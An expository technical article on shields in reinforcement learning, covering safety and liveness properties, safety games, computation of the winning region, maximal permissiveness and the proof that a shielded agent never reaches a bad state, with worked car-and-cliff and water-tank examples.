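# Shields that ensure a bad event never happens: safety guarantees and maximal permissiveness in reinforcement learning

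## What a shield is and what it promises

A shield is a component placed between a learning agent and its environment. It blocks or replaces any action that could lead to an event the designers have ruled out, such as a drone hitting a building. In the classical form, the designers tolerate no probability of that event. They compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment, and it operates during and after training. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The tools for building shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that programs and circuits behave as required.

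### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and picks an action, after which the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. When the wind is from the southwest, the action "north" in cell 4A moves the drone to cell 4B with probability $p$ and to cell 5B, where there is a building, with probability $1-p$.

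An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy may be random, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The goal of learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know the probabilities $P$ at the start, so it has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of them cause harm.

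Punishing accidents with a negative reward does not prevent them early in training, since the agent learns of the punishment by incurring it. The finished policy may also still have accidents. Suppose the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into lava, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A short route takes ten steps and ends in the lava one time in twenty; a detour takes twenty-five steps and carries no risk. If the fall also happens at step ten, the short route is worth $0.99^{10} \times (0.95 - 0.05) \approx 0.81$ and the detour $0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$. The optimal policy therefore takes the short route and sometimes falls into the lava. A heavier penalty can make the detour optimal, but for any finite penalty a small enough risk is still worth taking for a shorter route.

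Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with those same two rewards in a small grid world where slippery tiles border on lava. Without a shield, the agent's reward settled at a reasonable level, but the agent kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, where an adversary patrols, the unshielded agent never learned to keep away, and the count of captures rose steadily until the end of training. These are toy worlds, with results averaged over five runs, but they show that a reasonable reward curve is not evidence that an agent is safe.

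A more careful approach, the constrained MDP, separates harm from reward. The agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, the cost, within a budget. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object in *RECREG* that such a constraint holds only on average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the constraint allows one crash in a hundred episodes. A budget of zero would rule out crashes in theory, but the usual algorithms for these problems give no formal guarantee that their policies meet the constraints (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*). Many of these algorithms also need accidents as data. According to *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), even a safety critic, a learned estimate of how risky each action is, needs data from unsafe transitions before it can estimate anything.

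### Bad things and good things

A requirement that something bad never happens is called a safety property. In 1977, Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist working on concurrent programs, distinguished safety properties from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined both, and the shielding literature still relies on those definitions.

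A property $P$ is the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can bring back into $P$. For example, "the water level never falls below one litre" is a safety property, and a bad prefix ends when the level drops below one litre. Other safety properties are that two processes never use the same resource at once and that a server handles requests in the order they arrive.

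By contrast, $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in $P$, so it is never too late to satisfy $P$. Examples are "the program terminates" and "every request eventually gets an answer". A drone that has circled for a week has not yet violated "the package eventually arrives". Adding a deadline makes this a safety property, because "the package arrives within 30 minutes" is permanently violated once 30 minutes pass without a delivery.

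Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that each is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a requirement $P$, let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let $L$ consist of all runs except those that lie in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. The runs common to $\bar P$ and $L$ are then exactly those of $P$. To see that $L$ is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in $L$. All its continuations would then lie in $\bar P$ but outside $P$, and deleting them from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains $P$, which contradicts the choice of $\bar P$. For example, "The drone delivers the package and hits nothing on the way" combines a ban on collisions before delivery with a demand for eventual delivery. A classical shield enforces the ban and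 leaves delivery to the learner and its reward.

The safety and liveness parts can still interfere with each other. If the wind lets a drone into a courtyard but never out again, flying in breaks no safety rule but makes delivery impossible. Requiring delivery therefore also forbids flying in, which is a finite piece of behaviour. Dederichs and Weber criticized the 1985 definitions for this kind of anomaly. In *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View*, Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991) conceded that, in practice, most reasonable specifications pair a safety property with a liveness property that remains achievable as long as the safety property holds.

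### From a timed rule to a bad state

Some safety properties concern single states, and for those a list of forbidden states is enough. Others concern the order or timing of events. The running example of Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the paper that brought shields to reinforcement learning, has both. An agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds (and likewise once closed). With one time step per second, the opening rule reads as follows in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about sequences:

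$$G\big((\mathit{close} \wedge X\,\mathit{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\mathit{open} \wedge XXX\,\mathit{open})\big)$$

$G$ stands for "at every step" and $X$ for "at the next step". Whenever the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must stay open for the two steps after that.

Whether closing the valve now would break the rule depends on when the valve opened, which a single snapshot of the tank doesn't show. A finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states, tracks this by reading the valve position at each step and changing state accordingly. For the opening rule, five states are enough if the valve starts closed.

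| Current state | Next state if the valve is open | Next state if the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open, 1st second | Closed |
| Open, 1st second | Open, 2nd second | Bad |
| Open, 2nd second | Open, 3rd second or later | Bad |
| Open, 3rd second or later | Open, 3rd second or later | Closed |
| Bad | Bad | Bad |

The sequence closed, open, open, closed ends in the state "Bad", which the automaton can never leave. The sequences that lead to "Bad" are exactly the bad prefixes of the rule, and this is one of them. The automaton for the full specification also counts the seconds after each closing and checks the water level.

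The next step is to run the automaton alongside the MDP. Each state of the combined model, called the product, is a pair $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. Goodall and Belardinelli write $L(s')$ for the facts that hold in state $s'$ (in the tank, the water level and the valve position) and $\Delta$ for the automaton's transition table. Action $a$ leads from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ with the same probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ as in the MDP, where $q' = \Delta(q, L(s'))$. Because the automaton is deterministic, the product only splits states and adds no new behaviour to the environment. For example, "half full, valve open" becomes three states, according to how long the valve has been open, and closing the valve is permissible in only one of them.

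A pair whose second component is "Bad" is a bad state of the product. A run violates the rule exactly when it reaches one, hence

$$\Pr(\text{the rule holds}) = 1 - \Pr(\text{the run ever reaches a bad state}).$$

In this way, every rule that an automaton can check becomes a requirement to stay out of certain states. A shield designer therefore needs only one method, with no special treatment of timing or order.

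The reduction can produce a very large model. Alechina and Logan note in their lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* that the automaton for a temporal-logic formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the product multiplies its size by that of the environment model. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a combined model of only 602 states. The reduction also fails for some safety properties, because a finite automaton can count only up to a fixed number. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), mention a factory in which machines must never have taken more parts from a buffer than other machines have put in. A finite automaton can check this safety property if the buffer has a fixed capacity, but not if its size is unlimited.

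### Two promises

Blocking the last action before an accident is often too late. In the tank, the shield has to forbid opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which six litres may flow in and none out. A classical shield therefore allows an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid bad states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield can either list the allowed actions before the agent chooses (a pre-shield) or check the agent's choice and replace it if it isn't allowed (a post-shield).

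Two guarantees follow, safety and maximal permissiveness, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the defining strengths of classical shields. Safety means that any policy run under the shield, even an untrained one or one designed to crash, never reaches a bad state, provided it starts in the winning region. Maximal permissiveness means that the shield never changes the choices of a policy that would never reach a bad state on its own.

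Either promise is easy to keep alone. A traffic light that stays red in all directions causes no collisions at the crossing, and a shield that never intervenes never restricts the agent. A shield that keeps both promises is useful because a designer can attach it to an agent without inspecting the agent or worrying that the shield will make a good one worse.

In the second promise, "safe" has a strict meaning. A policy that reaches a bad state with probability one in a billion is not safe in the classical sense, so the shield will interfere with it. Heck and colleagues observe that when nearly every action carries some tiny risk, a maximally permissive shield may still block most of the actions an agent would otherwise take. Both promises also hold only within the model. If the model omits a way for the drone to crash, the shield does not prevent that crash.

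### Where the idea came from

Control engineers studied a similar pair of promises in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, considered systems that run as a sequence of discrete events, such as production lines. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. The designer specifies a set of legal event sequences, and Ramadge and Wonham asked how much of that set a supervisor can permit without an uncontrollable event ever leading out of it. The answer is the largest "controllable" part, which is unique because the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. They later called a supervisor that permits exactly this part "minimally restrictive".

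Their example is a maze of five rooms with a cat and a mouse, in which the supervisor can shut every door but one. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The computed supervisor lets either animal leave its room, but once one has left, it shuts doors to keep the other in its own room. Recent work in the field, such as *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues, 2025), still lists safety and maximal permissiveness among the four aims of a supervisor. A third aim is that the system can always go on to complete its task, which in the maze means returning both animals to their starting rooms. The two promises of a classical shield do not include this aim.

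Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the word "shield" in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), with hardware in mind. A circuit may be too large to verify, or its maker may not disclose its design, but only a few of its properties are critical. For a traffic-light controller, they chose three: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never switches from one road to the other without a red phase in between. The shield reads the controller's output and changes it only when it would break one of these rules. Earlier techniques for enforcing rules on running programs halted the program or delayed actions until they were shown to be harmless. But a circuit must produce an output at every tick, so the shield must correct errors immediately, without information about what comes next.

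In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to learning agents instead of circuits. The traffic light's shield had to handle any input. That requirement would be impossible to meet for a learning agent controlling a water tank, because no policy would be safe if the tank could gain fifty litres in a second. They therefore added an abstraction, a coarse finite model of what the environment can do, which needs to cover only what matters for safety. For the tank, that means the level, the flows and the valve. The agent still has to learn how heating cost depends on the water level, which nobody knows in advance.

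## Computing the states from which safety can be guaranteed

A classical shield keeps the agent inside the winning region, so the designer must compute that region first. They turn the MDP into a game and work backwards from the bad states, collecting every state from which the environment can make a bad state unavoidable. Könighofer and colleagues call these states dangerous, and all the others form the winning region.

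### Replacing chance with an opponent

The safety game is played on the product model from the previous section, in which the only requirement is to stay out of bad states. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, that is, all $s'$ with $P(s' \mid s,a) > 0$. In each round, the agent picks an action $a$ in the current state $s$, and its opponent, the environment, then picks any state in $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ as the next one. The environment wins if the play ever reaches a bad state, and the agent wins if the play goes on forever without reaching one.

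In the delivery drone's grid, for instance, the action "north" in cell 3A takes the drone to 3B or, if the wind pushes it off course, to 4B. The MDP gives each outcome a fixed probability, whereas in the game the environment chooses between them and may pick the more harmful one every time.

The winning region $W$ contains the states from which the agent has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Choosing at random doesn't help the agent, because the environment moves after seeing the action. A random choice is winning only if every action the agent might draw is winning.

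Könighofer and colleagues give two reasons to use such a game. Designers may not have enough data to estimate the probabilities, and some environments contain real opponents, such as a second drone that might be trying to collide with the first. For a shield that tolerates no risk at all, treating wind as an opponent is also exact, although it looks far too pessimistic because wind has no intentions.

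### Working backwards from the bad states

Searching forwards would mean following plays that never end. Searching backwards takes finitely many rounds. Let $D_0$ be the set of bad states. Each round adds the states in which every action could lead into the set found so far:

$$D_i = D_{i-1} \cup \{\, s : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap D_{i-1} \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a \text{ available in } s \,\}$$

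In the drone's grid, cell 4A joins the set in the first round, because moving north and moving east can both lead to 5B, where the building is. The second and third rounds add cells further from the building. In general, the $i$-th set contains the states from which the opponent can force a visit to a bad state in at most $i$ steps (*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, 2014). A state's rank is the first round in which it appears, and bad states have rank 0.

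The sets only grow and the model is finite, so they stop growing after at most $|S|$ rounds. Let $D$ be the final set. The environment can force a bad state from any state in $D$. Any state outside $D$ has at least one action that cannot lead into $D$, since otherwise another round would have added the state. The agent can take such an action at every step and stay outside $D$ forever. Hence $W = S \setminus D$. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) calls a set like $W$ a trap, because one player (here the environment) cannot move the play out of it.

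*The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) instead starts with all states and removes the losing ones. For a set $X$, let $\mathrm{Safe}(X)$ contain every state that is not bad and has some action $a$ with $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq X$. Applying $\mathrm{Safe}$ repeatedly to the full set of states shrinks it until it stops changing, which leaves $W$. This makes $W$ the greatest fixpoint of $\mathrm{Safe}$, the largest set with $X = \mathrm{Safe}(X)$. There are usually smaller fixpoints, such as the empty set, but a shield built on the empty set would block every action.

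A naive program goes through every transition in every round. With $m$ transitions, that can take about $|S| \cdot m$ steps. A better program looks only at what has changed, and keeps a counter for each state of how many of its actions are still safe:

```
for each state s:
    count[s] ← number of actions available in s
for each state s and action a available in s:
    safe[s,a] ← true
D ← bad states
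queue ← bad states

while queue is not empty:
    remove a state t from queue
    for each pair (s,a) with t in Post(s,a):
        if safe[s,a]:
            safe[s,a] ← false
            count[s] ← count[s] − 1
            if count[s] = 0 and s is not in D:
                add s to D and to queue

W ← all states not in D
```

One dangerous next state is enough to rule out an action, because the environment can choose that state. A state becomes dangerous only when all its actions have been ruled out. Each state enters the queue at most once, so the program examines each transition $(s,a,t)$ at most once, and the running time is proportional to $m$. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same $O(m)$ bound for games on graphs. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives the bound as $O(|S| \cdot |A|)$, which is equivalent if each action has only a few possible outcomes.

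Linear time is close to the best possible, since just reading the model takes that long. The difficulty is the model's size, because each added feature multiplies the number of states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, can make the model much smaller.

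### Why only possibility matters

Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$ that any policy can achieve. More exactly, it is the infimum over all policies, including random ones and ones that depend on the past. In a finite MDP,

$$V_{\min}(s) = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad s \in W.$$

One direction is immediate. From a state in $W$, the agent can follow its winning strategy, which avoids bad states whatever happens, so the probability of reaching one is 0.

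For the other direction, take a state $s$ outside $W$ with rank $i$, and let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. We show by induction on the rank that every policy reaches a bad state from $s$ within $i$ steps with probability at least $p^i$. At rank 0 the state is bad, so the probability is $1 = p^0$. At rank $i \geq 1$, whichever action the policy draws, some possible next state has rank at most $i-1$, and the MDP moves there with probability at least $p$. From that state, whatever the policy does afterwards, it reaches a bad state within $i-1$ steps with probability at least $p^{i-1}$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $p^i$. This holds for each action, so it also holds for any random mixture of actions. Therefore $V_{\min}(s) \geq p^i > 0$.

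If an opponent can force a crash in $i$ moves, then $i$ unlucky draws in a row can cause the same crash, and any finite series of possible draws has positive probability. Alshiekh and colleagues use this argument to justify forbidding an action. They consider an environment in which every next step that the abstraction permits is equally likely. If the opponent can force a violation after the action, it can do so in finitely many steps, so the violation has positive probability in this environment whatever the learner does later.

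The proof works only if the MDP is finite. Suppose a state has infinitely many actions $1, 2, 3, \dots$, and action $n$ leads to a bad state with probability $1/n$ and otherwise to a harmless one. Every action carries some risk, so the state is outside $W$. But the agent can make the risk arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough $n$, so $V_{\min}$ is 0. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, because the bound $p^i$ is the same for every policy.

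The result means that a designer can build a classical shield knowing only what can happen, not how likely it is. The winning region is the same whether a gust hits the drone in 5% of moves or in one move in a million, and it can change only if gusts become impossible. The risks it excludes may be extremely small. With $p = 0.001$ and a rank of 10, the guaranteed minimum risk is only $10^{-30}$.

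Such numbers are also a reason to use the graph algorithm. Pranger and Könighofer's tool computes a risk for every state-action pair, so one computation can serve several risk thresholds. At threshold zero, however, a numerical method must distinguish a risk of $10^{-30}$ from zero, and careless rounding would treat the two as equal. The graph algorithm does no arithmetic with probabilities, so rounding cannot affect it.

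Replacing chance with an opponent would not be exact for a liveness property. If each attempt to land succeeds with probability one half, a drone that keeps trying will eventually land with probability 1, but an opponent could make every attempt fail.

### Which actions are safe

Once $W$ is known, the rule for a shield is short. In a state $s$ of $W$, an action $a$ is safe exactly when

$$\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W.$$

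For every state in $W$, the safe actions are those whose entry in `safe` is still true when the program above finishes, so the shield only has to look up an entry in a table while the agent is running.

Such a table sometimes forbids only one move. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) gives an example with six positions, *a* to *f*, in which the agent must never reach *f*. The winning region is *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the only move to forbid is the one from *d* to *e*. From *e*, the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding *f*, even though *e* is not itself bad.

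The rule depends only on the current state, because the product model already records the relevant past. Cano Córdoba credits a 1995 paper by Thomas with the result that safety games require no further memory.

Heck and colleagues define safe actions through probabilities instead. For them, an action is safe in $s$ if it leaves the minimum risk unchanged:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s') = V_{\min}(s).$$

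Inside $W$ the right-hand side is 0. A sum of non-negative terms is 0 only if every term is 0, so every possible next state must have $V_{\min} = 0$ and therefore lie in $W$. This means the two definitions agree inside $W$. Outside $W$, every action can lead to a dangerous state. The classical rule therefore allows no actions there, while the definition by Heck and colleagues still selects the lowest-risk actions.

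If the initial state lies outside $W$, no shield can guarantee safety absolutely, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend weakening the safety requirement where possible. If a running system leaves $W$ despite the shield, it needs a fallback, such as braking, landing, or taking the least risky action.

### A car and a cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the need to plan ahead using the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it gets there. A small version of this problem can be solved by hand. The car is $d$ cells from the cliff and moves at $v$ cells per step. In each step it changes its speed by +1, 0 or −1, never going below 0, and then moves forward at the new speed. It has gone over the cliff once $d \leq 0$.

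Suppose that the car brakes at every step. It moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to 0, which adds up to

$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 + 0 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

Under constant braking, the car travels a distance of $v(v-1)/2$ before it stops, so it stops in time if $d$ is greater than this. Otherwise no plan works, because the speed after $k$ steps is at least $v-k$ whatever the car does, so every plan covers at least as much distance as constant braking. A state is therefore in the winning region exactly when $d > v(v-1)/2$.

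The backward algorithm arrives at the same boundary round by round. This table shows the distances at which each round finds the car to be in danger, leaving out the bad states themselves:

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Safe distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 or more |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 2 or more |
| 3 | 1–2 | 3 | – | – | 4 or more |
| 4 | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6 | – | 7 or more |
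| 5 | 1–4 | 5–7 | 8–9 | 10 | 11 or more |

A car at $d=6$ with $v=3$ is in a safe state, since 6 is greater than 3. The safe-action rule compares the three possible next states with the boundary.

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance must exceed | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Keep speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 6 | No |

The shield allows only braking, although the cliff is still six cells away and none of the three actions takes the car over it in this step.

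A simpler check might forbid only actions that take the car over the cliff in the next step. At $d=6$, $v=3$ it would allow all three actions. Suppose the car keeps its speed and arrives at $d=3$, $v=3$. The check now forbids keeping the speed and accelerating, so the car brakes and arrives at $d=1$, $v=2$. Even braking would now move the car one more cell and over the cliff, so the check forbids every action, but this is two steps after the last chance to prevent the crash.

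Looking further ahead helps, but the designer would have to know how many steps are enough. At $d=6$, $v=3$, a two-step check would rule out accelerating, because it leads to a state of rank 1. Ruling out keeping the speed would take a three-step check, because it leads to a state of rank 2. Faster cars would need checks with even more steps. The backward algorithm doesn't need a preset number of steps, because it continues until a round adds no new states.

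So far the environment has had no choices in this example. Suppose now that the road is icy, and each attempt to brake fails with probability 1/1000, leaving the speed unchanged. At $d=6$ and $v=1$, a car that keeps trying to brake goes over the cliff only after six failures in a row, which has probability $10^{-18}$. But the state is still outside the winning region, because the opponent can make the brakes fail every time. The same is true of every state in which the car is moving, whatever the distance. The winning region therefore contains only states in which the car is stationary, so the shield would never let it start moving.

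If the designers know that the brakes never fail twice in a row, they can add this to the model, with one extra bit of state to record whether the last attempt failed. In the worst case, the brakes then fail once at each speed, which adds $v + (v-1) + \dots + 1$ cells to the stopping distance and brings the total to $v^2$. A car whose last attempt at braking succeeded is safe exactly when $d > v^2$. At a distance of six cells, it may travel at a speed of 2, so the shield is useful again. This change came from ruling out consecutive failures, and the exact failure probability made no difference in either version.

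### The water tank

The hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues adds an environment with real choices and a rule that the valve must keep each new position for three seconds. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in either case. The level, measured in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99.

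With the valve open, the level therefore rises by between $1-1=0$ and $2-0=2$ litres a second. With the valve closed, it falls by between 0 and 1 litre a second. Over three seconds, an open valve can add 6 litres, so the level must be at most $99-6=93$ when the valve opens, as mentioned earlier. The level can fall by 3 litres over three seconds with the valve closed, so it must be at least $1+3=4$ when the valve closes.

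These limits are also sufficient, because the agent can always keep the level safe once the three seconds are over. If the tank is at 99 litres with the valve open, the agent can close the valve, and the level then cannot rise. If the tank is at 1 litre with the valve closed, the agent can open the valve, and the level then cannot fall because at least as much water flows in as out.

Once the valve is free to move, the safe-action rule gives these limits:

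| Valve now | Open in the next second | Closed in the next second |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Level at most 93 | Level at least 2 |
| Open | Level at most 97 | Level at least 4 |

Keeping the valve as it is commits the agent for only one second, so those limits are looser. At 95 litres, for example, the agent may keep an open valve open for another second but may not open a closed one. At every level from 1 to 99, at least one of the two choices is safe.

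Alshiekh and colleagues build the game by combining an automaton for the rules with one for the behaviour of the water. The game's 602 states are consistent with a hundred water levels times six valve conditions (open or closed, for one second, two seconds, or three or more), plus two special states. One represents all violations of the rules. The other represents all cases in which the real tank has departed from the model, and these cases count as wins for the agent.

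Most of the 602 states are winning. The flow bounds show which states are dangerous without being bad, and among levels from 1 to 99 there are only nine:

- The valve opened one second ago, and the level is 96, 97, 98 or 99.
- The valve opened two seconds ago, and the level is 98 or 99.
- The valve closed one second ago, and the level is 1 or 2.
- The valve closed two seconds ago, and the level is 1.

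In all nine states, the valve has to stay where it is for at least one more second, so the agent can only break the timing rule. The backward algorithm finds six in its first round and three in its second, then stops. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the whole shield in less than a second on a desktop computer.

A dangerous state does not always lead to a violation. Suppose the valve closes at 3 litres. If a full litre flows out in each of the next three seconds, the tank runs dry. If no water flows out in one of those seconds, the level stops at 1 litre. The shield forbids closing the valve in either case, because the outflow is not known in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point about a state in their game where closing the valve might not lead to a violation.

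The winning region can also be empty. This happens with a much smaller tank, in which the level must stay between 1 and 6 litres. Opening the valve is never safe, because even at 1 litre the level could rise to 7. But if the valve stays closed, the tank may run dry, so every state with a closed valve is dangerous. States with an open valve are dangerous too, because the valve must close before the tank overflows, which leads to one of the closed-valve states. The algorithm eventually removes every state, and no shield exists for this tank. A shield would exist if the tank had one more litre of room, or if the valve had to keep its position for only two seconds. In the second case, opening the valve at 1 litre could raise the level to 5 at most, and the agent could keep the tank within its limits forever.

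## Why a shielded agent never reaches a bad state

A classical shield keeps any agent safe just by looking up actions in its table of safe ones while the agent is running.

### The guarantee

Heck and colleagues treat a shield as a function that turns one policy into another. Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the agent's own policy chooses action $a$ after the history $h$. Let $A_W(s)$ be the set of safe actions in state $s$, where $W$ is again the winning region. If $h$ ends in $s$, the shielded policy $T(\pi)$ chooses each safe action $a$ with probability

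$$T(\pi)(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\sum_{b \in A_W(s)} \pi(b \mid h)}$$

and each unsafe action with probability 0. If the agent gives no probability to any safe action, the shield picks one of them at random.

When the car from the previous section is eight cells from the cliff at speed 3, it can safely brake or keep its speed, but it can't safely accelerate. If the agent would accelerate with probability 50%, keep its speed with probability 30% and brake with probability 20%, the shield changes these probabilities to 0%, 60% and 40%. If the agent would accelerate with probability 100%, the shield picks one of the other two actions with equal probability.

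Other shields choose the replacement differently. The post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues uses a fixed safe action for each situation, and a pre-shield leaves the choice to the agent. The guarantee is the same for all of them, because it requires only that the shielded agent never takes an unsafe action in $W$. If the initial state $s_0$ lies in $W$, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{T(\pi)}(\text{the run from } s_0 \text{ ever reaches a bad state}) = 0.$$

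### The proof

The proof rests on three facts:

1. The initial state $s_0$ lies in $W$.
2. Every state in $W$ has at least one safe action.
3. Every state that can follow a safe action lies in $W$.

The agent is assumed to start in a safe state. The backward algorithm ensures that every safe state has at least one safe action, and a safe action is defined as one that can lead only to safe states.

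Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps. We show by induction that $s_t$ is always in $W$. This holds at $t=0$ by assumption. Suppose that $s_t$ is in $W$. There is at least one safe action in $s_t$ for the shield to allow, so the agent takes a safe action. Whatever the environment does next, $s_{t+1}$ is also in $W$. The run therefore never leaves $W$, and since $W$ contains no bad states, it never reaches one. Könighofer and colleagues call the winning region "inductive" because the agent can always move from one safe state to another.

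The argument does not use probabilities, so it shows slightly more than the formula above. No run that the model allows, however unlikely, reaches a bad state.

The guarantee fails if any of the three facts is missing. Suppose a designer checks only that the average result of an allowed action lies in $W$, rather than every possible result. In the water tank, let the average inflow through an open valve be 1.5 litres a second and the average outflow 0.5 litres a second. The shield would then allow the valve to open at 95 litres, because the expected level after three seconds is about 98 litres and the limit is 99. But with full inflow and no outflow, the level would reach 101 litres, and by the time the shield detected the fast rise, the valve would have to stay open.

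If a state has no safe action, the shield deadlocks because the agent must act but the shield has no action to allow. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a correct shield to allow at least one action at every step. Without this requirement, a shield that blocked every action would count as correct, since no run could reach a bad state.

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) give a small example of deadlock in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*. Their enforcer sits between a program and its environment and may change inputs and outputs, but may not halt, delay or drop them. The example's rule permits any first event and forbids every second one. This rule is a safety property, but no enforcer of this kind can enforce it. The enforcer has to let the first event through because it is harmless, and then every correction of the second event breaks the rule.

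They prove that their enforcers can enforce a safety property exactly when every state of its automaton, except the violating one, has at least one event that doesn't lead to a violation. Repeatedly merging dead-end states into the violating state can repair some properties that fail this test. This is similar to how the backward algorithm collects dangerous states. In the example above, the merging reaches the initial state, so no repair is possible.

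A drone's shield cannot change the wind, so in each state it needs an action that is harmless in every wind the model allows. This condition is stricter than the one for the enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues, which can edit what the program receives from its environment and so needs only one harmless event per state.

### From single steps to whole runs

Checking one action at a time is enough to keep a run of any length safe, because the designer already accounted for the whole future when computing $W$. The shield only has to check that the next state lies in $W$.

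It also matters that the check allows no risk at all. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in one at each step:

$$\Pr(\text{ever bad}) \leq \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(s_t \text{ is bad}).$$

Under a classical shield, every term is 0, so the sum is 0. If a check instead allowed an independent one-in-a-million risk of an accident at each step, the agent would have about a 63% chance of an accident within a million steps.

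The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the safe actions, so it holds for an untrained agent that acts at random and for an adversarial agent that knows exactly how the shield works. The adversarial agent can steer towards the edge of $W$ and stay there, but no safe action leads out of $W$.

The guarantee also covers an agent that changes as it learns. The whole learning algorithm is itself a policy, since its next action depends, perhaps randomly, on everything that has happened so far. The guarantee therefore holds from the first step of training and, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, does not depend on how fast learning converges. But training usually consists of many episodes, and each one has to start in $W$.

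Heck and colleagues calculated the risk of reaching a bad state for three kinds of agent in four small models. A greedy agent ignored safety, a timid one had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and a third picked its actions at random. Without a shield, the random agent's risk was 0.73 in a slippery corridor with a pit and 0.96 in a drone delivery task. With the classical shield, the risk was zero for every agent in every model. Könighofer and colleagues also saw no violations when they trained a shielded delivery drone for about 120,000 steps in a grid with a second drone. Their shield was based on a model in which the second drone tries to collide with the first. The proof leads us to expect these results, since the shields and the tests relied on the same models. The results are evidence that the software works as intended, but they show little about how a shield would perform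 in a real environment.

### Outside the winning region

No shield, however much memory it uses, can give this guarantee from a state outside $W$. An agent and its shield together form a policy, and the previous section showed that every policy, even one that uses the whole history, has a positive probability of reaching a bad state from such a state.

An agent can still end up outside $W$, for instance if an operator switches on the shield when the system is already in danger, or if the environment does something the model rules out. The shield then has no safe action to allow, so Könighofer and colleagues suggest falling back on either a predefined action, such as braking, or the action with the lowest risk.

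The lowest-risk action can be a good choice when there is still a chance to recover. On the icy road from the previous section, the brakes fail one time in a thousand, so a moving car is always outside $W$. At speed 1 and six cells from the cliff, the risk is $10^{-18}$ if the car brakes now and $10^{-15}$ if it keeps its speed for one more step first. The lowest-risk rule therefore selects braking. In 999 cases out of 1000 the car stops at once, which returns it to $W$ and restores the full guarantee.

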